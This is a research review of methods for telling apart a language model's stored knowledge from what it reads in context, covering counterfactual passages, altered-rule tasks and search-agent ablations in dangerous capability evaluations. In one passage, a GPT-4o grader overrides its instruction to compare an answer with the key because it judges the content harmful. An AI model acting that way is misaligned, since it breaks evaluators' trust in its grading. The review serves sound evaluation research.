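# Separating Stored Knowledge from In-Context Reasoning in Dangerous Capability Evaluations

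## What is the difference between what a model stores and what it works out from its context?

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes on its training examples, which for a language model are very large collections of text. The weights normally stay fixed after training. They hold whatever the model has retained, from the capital of France to the grammar of Portuguese, though nobody can read the facts directly from them.

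Everything else reaches the model as text while it is in use. The prompt is the text that a user or a program gives it. The context is all the text the model receives or fetches while answering, including the prompt, attached documents, search results and the output of other programs. Retrieval means fetching documents from a collection or from the web and placing them in the context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes retrieval as a very common remedy for models whose stored knowledge is incomplete or out of date. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, so it can search, read the results, run code and choose its next step based on what comes back, with little human supervision. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), people identified a model's capability almost entirely with its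 weights when developers first deployed modern language models. That assumption is no longer safe for agents, because much of what an agent uses comes from outside its weights.

### Asking with and without the page

*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025), a study of models whose prompts contradict their training, uses a notation that lets a tester measure this distinction. M is the model, q is a question, and c is the context, meaning background material supplied with the question. (Strictly speaking, the question is part of the context too.) The model's parametric knowledge about q, named after the parameters, or weights, is M(q), its answer with no tools and nothing relevant in the prompt besides the question. The model's contextual answer is M(c, q), its answer when given the background material as well.

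This definition is based on behaviour, so applying it doesn't require finding where the network stores a fact. It also covers mistakes. If a model replies that the capital of Australia is Sydney, that answer is part of its parametric knowledge, because the term refers to the source of an answer, whether or not the answer is right. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) uses a narrower definition, counting a question as known only if the model answers it correctly without context. Tests of dangerous capabilities mostly need the narrower definition, since they give marks for correct answers.

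A closed-book test measures M(q), the model's answer to the question alone, while an open-book test measures M(c, q), its answer when the context c contains the relevant material. A test with retrieval also requires the system to find c itself. Closed-book and open-book results can only be compared on questions that make sense without the context. Shaier and colleagues excluded questions such as "What did the narrator mean by...", for which a closed-book answer would be uninformative.

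Imagine a museum, the Tarnwick Lock Museum, that only a handful of web pages mention. A model asked what year it opened could reach the right answer, 1964, in four ways. If the training text included a tourist board's page with the date and the model retained it, the model can answer by recall. If it retained nothing, it can still read the year from the museum's own history page, provided the user has pasted that page in. The user might instead paste in two pages that don't give the opening year. One mentions that the museum opened in the summer the town's railway station closed, and the other, a page of railway history, dates the closure to 1964. Combining the two facts is in-context reasoning, which means working an answer out from the context instead of recalling it. Finally, if the test is multiple-choice, with 1685, 1790, 1964 and 2150 as the options, a model with no information about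 Tarnwick can rule out the future date, consider that most small local museums date from the twentieth century, and pick 1964.

All four cases get the same mark. Removing the answer options makes the guess much less likely to succeed, and removing the pages exposes the two models that depended on them. Adding a page shows less. If M(q) is wrong and M(c, q) is right, and the result holds up over repeated tries, the page made the difference. If M(q) was already right, an open-book success is uninformative, since the model may have used the page or may have answered from memory again. *MemoReason* (2026) uses the name "Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis" for the suspicion that models often rely on memory as a shortcut in reasoning tasks. One way to check is to change the year on the page to 1971 and see which year the model gives.

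### Evaluations, thresholds and uplift

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles such risks, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers, and sometimes outsiders, run these evaluations before release. In a recent example, described in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the public did. It tested several variants of the same underlying model, including one without the biological safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what a model could have answered. SecureBio found the model highly capable across its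 benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer has committed to act. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices, meaning people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI will not deploy a model at this level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development. These rules come from the April 2025 version, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way. The thresholds still applied that September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first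 to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The comparison with 2021 involves uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Uplift is usually measured in a controlled trial where one group gets the model and another does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists such studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security, along with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, most developers' frameworks set similar requirements: the people helped must be non-experts, the help must be enough for them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the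 model must give expert-level instruction with "material" uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for using "material" as its threshold without giving a number.

### Why the source of a score matters

None of these thresholds distinguishes between help that came from the model's weights and help that came from a web page. In one sense that is right, because the source makes no difference to the victim of an attack, but it matters a good deal for at least three choices a developer has to make before any attack.

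One decision that depends on this distinction is whether to release a model. Suppose the model scores well on a hard biology test. If the answers came from its weights, anyone who gets the model also gets the knowledge. If it is an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights, change them and connect them to tools, and the developer cannot recall it. If the answers came from documents that the testers supplied, the release gives users a model that is skilled at reading and combining documents, and the danger depends on which documents they can get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. When a single score combines both sources, it is hard to tell which kind of help the developers were guarding against.

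Whether the model has tools also matters. A model that does badly closed-book but well with documents can become more capable when its developer turns on web search. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this, since "significant new features" can make an old assessment obsolete and call for a new one. Its Critical cybersecurity threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", and OpenAI found that Astra meets that threshold "with the right tools and access". OpenAI also treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model may do later, because the software around models keeps improving.

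The third is whether removing knowledge would help. Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the training data, or try to make a finished model unlearn them. Both methods are meant to reduce M(q). If the missing material is on a public page, and M(c, q) is as good after the removal as before, then anyone with a search engine can undo most of the benefit. Removal helps more when the model would have recalled something its users would struggle to find.

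### Why the division is a matter of degree

Reasoning always draws on something stored, so some answers depend on both stored knowledge and context. Even in the Tarnwick case, the model that combined two pages needed stored knowledge of English, of what a railway station is, and that a summer falls within a single year. A tester therefore has to decide which stored knowledge counts.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates factual knowledge, which is tied to named people, places and organisations, from domain-general knowledge, which is everything else, including arithmetic and physical laws. It uses two matching sets of documents, one about real entities and one in which those entities are renamed, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes "Caleb Ardent" and Toronto becomes "Metrovale". Recalling facts about Hinton doesn't help a model with the second set, but general knowledge still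 does. This distinction works well for encyclopaedia questions but less well for dangerous capabilities, because much of what separates an expert biologist or programmer from a novice is domain-general knowledge, which renaming can't remove. Gu and colleagues also point out that when a model fails on invented material, the reasoning may have been too hard, or the model may have lacked background it usually relies on.

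Reasoning also changes what a model can recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) put simple factual questions to models whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned on and off. Most of the questions left nothing to work out, but reasoning still helped. For Qwen3-32B, it nearly doubled the chance of at least one right answer in many attempts on one set of questions. Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26.2%, against 20.6% with reasoning off. More of the gain came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning. The researchers extracted those facts, deleted any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning off, which recovered most of the improvement. A closed-book test with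 reasoning on is therefore not quite M(q), because the model first writes its own short context c. That context may contain errors, and invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

Whether a fact counts as "stored" depends on the test. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applies two tests to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it, more often than not, after reading the passage that originally led up to it. It counts as known only if the model gets it right, more often than not, on each of four questions, two of which run backwards (from "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" to "Who played their first gig there?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models at the time of the tests, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Some of that gap follows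 from the definitions, since one success is enough to pass the first test and one failure is enough to fail the second. The gap is still large, and it matters for anyone who wants to certify that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. Models found the backward questions harder than the forward ones, but not when they only had to recognise the answer among options.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found a similar dependence on format inside the network. They followed 230 simple facts through the training of two open models, asking for each fact in six formats, such as filling a blank, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. If a model stored each fact in one place, a fact it could produce in one format should also be available in every other format it could already handle. In about half of the cases (47.9% for the smaller model,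 50.3% for the larger), it was not. They also found small groups of components that served one fact in one format. In a typical experiment, switching off such a group cut accuracy on that fact in that format by between 29% and 89%, but had little effect when the same fact was asked for in another way. The models were modest and the facts simple, and storage in frontier models may depend less on format. But Elhelo and colleagues reasonably warn that an unlearning method aimed at one format may leave the fact available in others, and that a test in that same format would not reveal this.

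The boundary between what models store and what they work out from context also shifts over time. MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions that each require several linked facts, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Gu and colleagues note that a later model, Llama 3.3 70B, scores over 26% on it without any documents (on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer). Researchers still use the set to test models' reading comprehension.

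## Which source does a model follow when its context contradicts its training?

Changing the year on the Tarnwick museum's page from 1964 to 1971 creates a knowledge conflict, where the context gives one answer and the model's parametric knowledge gives another. The altered page is a counterfactual context, a text deliberately changed so that recall and reading lead to different answers. The model's reply therefore usually shows whether it relied on recall or on the page.

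In some experiments of this kind, models kept repeating what they had learned in training, while in others they accepted almost anything in the context. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers wrote the context and what they told the model to do with it.

### How the experiment works

For example, *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) includes the question "Who took the first steps on the moon in 1969?" The tester first asks it without a passage. If the model answers "Neil Armstrong", the tester takes a passage that supports this answer and replaces Armstrong's name with that of Freddie Highmore, an English actor born in 1992. The tester then asks the question again with the altered passage. The reply "Neil Armstrong" now counts as parametric, "Freddie Highmore" as contextual, and anything else, such as "Buzz Aldrin" or a remark that the sources disagree, as other.

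In the notation of Bae and colleagues, the tester records the model's closed-book answer M(q), builds a conflicting context c′ from the question and that answer, and classifies the model's answer with the context present, M(c′, q). The context has to contradict the model's own answer, which may be wrong. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which the closed-book answer named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the conflicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Following the passage would have corrected the model's answer.

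Researchers often summarise the results as a memorisation ratio, the number of parametric replies divided by the total number of parametric and contextual replies. If 100 questions yield 30 parametric replies, 50 contextual and 20 other, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The ratio excludes the 20 other replies, so two models with the same ratio may differ greatly in how often they gave a third answer. A ratio near zero is also ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the lowest ratios include questions whose original answer the model may never have known.

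More careful studies therefore check that the closed-book answer is stable before they try to contradict it. Xie and colleagues had each model write out the background to its answer, then gave that text back as evidence and asked the question again. On one set of questions, between 2.3% and 16.6% of the answers changed, depending on the model, and the researchers discarded those questions. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept a question only if the model endorsed the same answer under several wordings and rejected the alternative. Of roughly 13,700 questions, this left 177 for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 7,250 for GPT-5.2, a far more capable OpenAI model from December 2025. A single closed-book reply is thus weak evidence of what a small model has stored.

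### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the name swap, known as entity substitution. Their program finds the answer in a passage and replaces every mention of it with another name, date or number. In one example, the passage is altered so that the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answers that America's enemy in the First World War was Germany.

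Most of the tests used T5, a Google language model, trained further on questions paired with passages. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly with the original passage. A version trained on real Google searches rarely gave the answer substituted into the passage more than half the time, and it went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time. A version trained on questions about news articles went back to the original answer up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining replies matched neither answer.

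Larger versions gave the original answer more often. On questions from the training data, or questions that shared answers with it, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% in small versions to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion parameters). The ratio also depends on how a model is trained. When Longpre and colleagues trained a model on altered passages as well, its ratio on familiar questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The amount of stored knowledge can hardly explain a drop of that size, and the model had instead learned to answer from the passage in this task.

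Aharoni and colleagues trained a version of T5 to give two answers to every question, one from the passage, labelled contextual, and one from its training, labelled parametric. The training examples included ordinary passages, passages with a swapped name, and empty or unrelated passages, for which the right contextual answer was "unanswerable". Given the altered moon passage, the model answered "Freddie Highmore" and "Neil Armstrong", each under the correct label. On the altered test passages, its contextual answer was right 84.9% of the time, against 66.8% for a model trained in the usual way, and its two answers were identical only 18.5% of the time.

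Those labels were less dependable than the figures suggest. In a passage on the founding of psychoanalysis, the researchers replaced Sigmund Freud with Robert Remak, and the model gave Remak as both answers. The parametric answer should also have stayed the same regardless of the passage, but it was right 31.1% of the time with no passage and 44.7% of the time with an altered one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model picked up hints from the altered text. For example, a passage that credits John Locke with the Pietà and the Sistine Chapel ceiling still points towards Michelangelo. The model also tended to repeat answers from the researchers' training questions, rather than drawing only on what it had learned before that training. When they restricted the test to questions whose answers had not appeared in the training questions, the parametric answer with no passage was right only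 7.4% of the time.

Leftover hints may also explain why models so often rejected passages with swapped names. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a passage makes London the capital of the USA and the site of the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The researchers instead had ChatGPT write new, fluent passages supporting the false answers. One makes Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites the French government's website and a royal palace. The same models tended to keep their own answers when given passages with swapped names, but mostly gave them up when given the fluent ones. With two fluent passages contradicting its answer and none supporting it, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7%, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4.

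*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that 47% of answers followed the model's training in the 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, while 96% followed the context in the work of Xie and colleagues. It attributes the gap to how coherent the passages were. That explanation has good support, because Xie and colleagues saw the difference within a single set of models. The two numbers are less well supported. Longpre and colleagues give a wide range of results and no overall 47%. Their paper does contain the figure 47.5%, but it is the share of made-up answers in a sample of 40 classed as "other". The 96% fits ChatGPT's ratio of 3.7%, but Vicuna-7B, a small open model, had a ratio of 44.9% on a set of multi-step true-or-false questions with the same kind of fluent passages.

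A lone contradicting passage is also unusual, since a search normally returns several documents. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage supporting the model's answer and one opposing it, GPT-4's memorisation ratio rose to 65.4%. Passage order strongly affected some models. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. Models sometimes give their memorised answer even when every document contradicts it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found memorisation ratios of 2–15% after altering every document the model received.

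### What newer models do when told which source to use

The early studies mostly assumed that a model should follow the text in its context. That assumption suits a user who wants a contract summarised, but not one who asks whether a web page is accurate. Sun and colleagues therefore held the conflict fixed and varied the task. They took questions from collections in which published sources disagree, so both answers had some support, and recorded which answer each of six models favoured. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. In one example, the model's answer is that the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, were made by a boulder thrown up by an asteroid. The plausible passage gives the cause as the gravity of Mars, and the absurd one gives it as a dance party.

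In one task, the model only had to copy out the relevant sentence, and a conflict between the passage and its own knowledge made little difference. In another, it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. On that task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. A reply counted as correct if it matched the answer the model had favoured earlier. Since the plausible passages came from real sources, some of the changed answers may have been defensible, but the model was still failing to follow the instruction to ignore the passage. The model also had trouble when it had to answer from the passage alone, scoring about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its own knowledge.

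Jeripity Venkata ran a simpler test on five newer models. It paired each of 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, with one sentence asserting a false answer. In one version, the model saw the sentence and then the question. In another, the model had already answered the question when the user mentioned a new source that disagreed. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

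| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the instruction was to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. (The last column may overstate the rate for the two open models. The paper's own breakdown of the same test implies about 63% for DeepSeek V3, probably because the headline figure leaves out replies that matched neither answer.)

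Jeripity Venkata argues from these results that earlier researchers were comparing different situations. If the model sees only a contradicting document, the quality of the document matters most. If the model has also given its own answer, how well it knows the fact matters most. After committing to an answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it up for 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.7% of questions about well-known ones. Instructions that name a source outweigh everything else. The evidence for the claims about the model's knowledge and the instructions is direct, but the claim about document quality rests on the older studies, because this experiment never varied how well the false sentence was written.

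The two studies seem to disagree about whether a strong model can disregard a document when asked. GPT-5.5 almost always did, while GPT-5.2 usually didn't when the passage was plausible. The difference between the tests may matter more than the difference between the models. Jeripity Venkata warned the models about errors and used a bare sentence as the document, sometimes with an absurd name in it. For example, one sentence named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BC as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Sun and colleagues used longer passages, many from real sources, on questions where the truth was open to dispute. GPT-5.2 recovered to 71.8% when their passages were absurd, which also suggests that it is much harder for a model to disregard a document that could well be right.

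Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, published in September 2026, show how much can depend on a few words. They gave 31 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, tens of thousands of prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same capital. Larger models relied more on memory on average, as in the earlier work, but model families differed widely. Training after the initial phase had no consistent effect either. Compared with the untuned versions, the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3 gave the remembered answer 20.9 percentage points more often, while its reasoning versions gave it 5 points less often. The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 points in Qwen3-14B.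 (The paper's abstract puts the largest such effect at 80.)

Fouilhé and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that models follow context because it is coherent. When a fluent passage elaborating on the false statement replaced the bare statement, every model followed the context more often, by a median of 19 points, which fits what Xie and colleagues found. But in the older Pythia models, placing an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question could have a similar effect. It raised one model's rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. Newer families responded inconsistently to the irrelevant text, and some relied on memory much more. Length or position may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of persuasive text in earlier experiments. Sun and colleagues similarly found that repeating a passage made models rely on it about as much as adding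 an explanation of why it was right.

These conflicts are all artificial. Augenstein reports that outright conflicts were rare when her group tested models on documents collected from real sources, and that models rejected the context less often than the invented examples would suggest. Her group also found that models were more likely to give up facts that never change than facts that change often, which is the reverse of what a user would want.

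### Why following the page does not show that the knowledge is missing

A model that repeats an error from a false passage about a technique may know nothing about the subject, or it may be following the passage despite knowing the correct answer. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rules out the first explanation by testing each of six models only on facts that the model had already answered correctly with no context. The benchmark is called EchoQA.

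When a passage in the context contradicted a fact and the instructions were to combine the passage with the model's own knowledge, few models kept their own answer in more than 10% of cases. The exception was OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Models kept their own answers much more often under stronger instructions, including one that required them to write down what they knew first. Even then, few models did so more than 60% of the time on scientific and factual questions.

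The results with irrelevant passages are more informative, because nothing in those passages contradicted what the model knew. When GPT-4o received questions it could already answer along with irrelevant documents, it chose "unknown" 50.4% of the time. That rate fell to 0.5% when it was instructed to state its own knowledge first. For o1, the rate fell from an already low 6.1% to 1.0%.

Models can also fail to use stored knowledge when a document is useful but incomplete. Some EchoQA questions require one fact from the passage and another from memory. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the passage states that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. On biological questions about invented organisms, most models did worse with a helpful but incomplete passage than with no passage. The researchers examined 200 questions that Llama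 3.1-70B answered correctly without the passage but incorrectly with it. In 93.5% of them, the model had relied on the passage and the answer options, sometimes claiming that it lacked the information. A model can therefore score lower open-book than closed-book on the same questions. If a dangerous capability evaluation supplies documents that cover only part of a subject, a low score may reflect how the model treats documents more than what it could do.

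These models date from 2024. Newer ones respond better to instructions, but they can still follow a false context when they know the right answer. In a version of Jeripity Venkata's test that reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence for 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly with no context and 98.3% of those it had answered wrongly, so knowing the fact made no visible difference. When the instructions told it to use its own knowledge, it gave the false answer only about 6% of the time.

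Some models follow the context because they have no stored answer to give instead. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, the smaller models seemed very faithful to the context on questions about who wrote a book, and almost never gave a remembered answer. But in a closed-book test, which asked the same questions without a false statement, GPT-2 and most of the Pythia models got none right. Only this test distinguishes them from a model that has stored the right answer but follows the context, because their replies look the same when the false statement is present.

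An answer that contradicts the context is decent evidence that the model has stored the knowledge. If a model answers "Neil Armstrong" when given a passage about Freddie Highmore, the name must have come from somewhere other than the passage. Hints in the text may have helped, but only if the model had stored the connection. An answer that follows the context is very weak evidence about what the model has stored, so a developer who has tried to remove some knowledge can't show that it is gone by pointing out that the model accepts a false account of the subject.

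### Changing the rules instead of the facts

A name swap suits questions whose answer is a name, date or number. To test whether a model can carry out a procedure or has only memorised its usual results, researchers change the rules of the task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, altered an assumption behind each of eleven familiar tasks. For example, it swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess, and numbered Python list positions from one instead of zero.

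Their arithmetic task asked models to add two-digit numbers in an unusual base. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and writes nine as 10. In base nine, the right-hand digits, 7 + 2, make nine, so the answer has a 0 on the right and 1 carries over. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, which gives another 0 and another carry. A model that replies "89" has almost certainly added in base ten out of habit, since base nine has no digit 9. A reply of "90" matches neither answer and might come from a carrying error.

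GPT-4, then the strongest model available, was nearly perfect at base-ten arithmetic and much worse in most other bases. Across the eleven tasks, models usually did better than chance on the altered versions but clearly worse than on the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied a good deal on procedures specific to the familiar versions.

That finding describes models from 2023. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1 on unusual variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It did much better than earlier models, and some of its largest gains were on these variants, but it still did better on common tasks and likely answers than on rare tasks and unlikely answers. Models have improved a lot since o1, and a current reasoning model that can write out each carry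 is unlikely to get two-digit sums in base nine wrong. Tests of this kind have to get harder as models improve if they are to keep separating recall from reasoning.

Bae and colleagues tested whether models follow altered programming rules. They had three small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, solve standard Python problems, and identified the functions and operators in each solution. Then they gave each model the same problems with a notice that one of those functions or operators was now obsolete, or that another function had replaced it. They graded the new code by running the usual checks with the obsolete function set to produce an error. All three models mostly kept using the code they had used before. The two larger models complied more often than the smallest one, whereas on questions about capitals and Olympic winners the larger models had relied more on memory.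 Following a new programming rule requires finding another way to solve the problem, which models that are better at programming do more successfully, while accepting a new fact requires only repeating it.

A failure on an altered task can therefore have several causes. The altered version may be harder. Most people understand base nine once someone has explained it, but would still make more mistakes in it than in base ten. Wu and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding an easier question on the same rule, such as which number follows another in the new base. A model that passes this check and gets the sum wrong understands the rule but can't apply it reliably. That could be because it relies on memorised results, or just because it lacks practice.

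The model may also treat the new rule as a mistake. In the tests by Bae and colleagues, compliance was lowest when the notice declared a Python operator obsolete, which the researchers found unsurprising because Python is very unlikely ever to withdraw an operator. A model that ignores such a notice may be sensibly doubting it, much as GPT-5.2 kept its own answer more often when the passage was absurd. A tester can't tell from the score alone whether the model doubted the rule or recited what it learned in training. The wrong answers help distinguish the two, as "89" does in the base-nine example, and so does the written reasoning when the model mentions the rule and explains why it didn't follow it.

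A model that succeeds under an altered rule may still be relying on recall. Programmers often use base 8 and base 16, for example, so the training data may well include arithmetic in those bases. An altered rule separates reasoning from recall only if the altered version was rare in the training data, and outsiders can't check this for most models.

### From film directors to hazardous knowledge

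None of these experiments tests a dangerous capability. They cover capitals, film directors, chess, arithmetic and everyday programming. The closest are the biology questions in EchoQA, which concern the properties of organisms, and the coding problems used by Bae and colleagues, which are unrelated to cyberattacks.

These designs would not carry over easily to dangerous capability evaluations. Longpre et al. and Aharoni et al. could only alter passages whose answer was a name, a date or a similar short item. Much of what worries biosecurity experts is practical skill, such as working out why a procedure failed, which has no one-word answer to alter. Altered rules come closer to testing that kind of skill, but they also raise the problems of difficulty and disbelief. A model with expert knowledge is also more likely to notice that a changed passage is wrong, so the most capable models might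 appear the least likely to use the documents they are given.

Grading is another obstacle. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark 50 free-text answers against an answer key. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, while two humans reached 0.90. One question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the answer key was "yes". The passage given to the tested model recommended home treatment with motor oil and sandpaper, and the model repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful, although it had been instructed to compare the answer with the key. A grader that knows a hazardous subject well, or has been strongly trained to avoid it, could misjudge a counterfactual test in the same way.

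Testers can also separate the two sources without showing the model false information. For example, they can block a search agent's access to the useful pages, or give a model the facts that unlearning was meant to remove.

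## How much of a search agent's score comes from memory?

When a tester records M(c, q) for a search agent, the agent has built the context c itself, one query at a time, and what it already knows affects which pages it looks for. A high score could mean that the agent is good at finding information, or that it already knew the answer and looked for a page confirming it.

Retrieval ablation helps separate these explanations. The tester removes search, or the useful documents behind it, and measures how far the score falls. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) reports both kinds of ablation and traces where the agents' queries came from. Most of its evidence concerns BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. The answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026)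 discusses one question whose answer is the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. The question identifies the state only through clues such as its population growth and the year its governor married.

### Removing the tools

The simplest ablation is to remove every tool and ask the questions closed-book. The researchers gave each model four tries at a question and counted it as solved if any try was right (pass@4). MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, solved 44.5% of BrowseComp closed-book. Across six models and four benchmarks, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. Newer models have since overtaken all six and probably store more knowledge.

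These figures are generous to memory. Four tries give a model four chances to guess, and the closed-book prompt told it to make its best educated guess when uncertain. A right answer doesn't show that the model had memorised that particular question either, since a model with broad knowledge can work out who or what fits the clues. Some answers may also have been in the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. (A leak can also cause search-time contamination, where an agent finds the test's answers online during the test.)

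Closed-book scores depend heavily on the model. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested twelve systems, all built on fairly small models, and found that almost none could answer BrowseComp questions without searching. The same systems remembered many answers to HotpotQA, an older set of questions about Wikipedia articles. GPT-5-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, got 60% of the HotpotQA questions right even when every page its search tool returned was false. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses HotpotQA to evaluate search agents should also run the questions without search.

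*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used such a baseline to choose a fixed model that would write the final answers from what the searchers found, so that it could compare search strategies. On 3,869 questions with no retrieval, a DeepSeek model gave exactly the right answer 36.65% of the time and Qwen3-32B 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen because it answered fewer questions from memory. That makes sense for comparing search strategies, although 18.58% is still a lot of remembered answers. A developer that wants to know how dangerous its own model is can't substitute one that answers less from memory.

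### Deleting the pages that support the answer

A closed-book test removes searching as well as the pages. To remove only the pages, a tester needs a search engine with known contents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one for 830 of the BrowseComp questions, with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about six evidence documents, which human annotators checked against the clues, and about half of those also contain the answer. Each question also has about 76 "hard negatives". Chen and colleagues collected these by splitting each question into simpler Google searches, so they tend to match part of the question without answering it.

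*LiveBrowseComp* deleted all the documents that supported the answers and left the rest. The agents could search as usual, but nothing they found could confirm the right answer. The table compares their scores with the closed-book scores, both as pass@4 percentages.

| Model | No tools | Search, with supporting pages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
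| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

When the search results were useless, every model scored much worse than it did with no tools. An agent that ignored those results and answered from memory would have scored about as well as it did without tools. The paper's explanation is that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses, and that they abandon correct guesses when they find no confirmation.

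That is plausible, but the two conditions differed in other ways. An agent searching the blocked index lacks the withheld material and also keeps finding pages that fit some of the clues but point to a wrong answer. The closed-book prompt also encouraged guessing, while the default prompt for searching agents told them to cross-check their sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that declined to name an answer it couldn't confirm was arguably following that prompt, but it would be scored as a failure.

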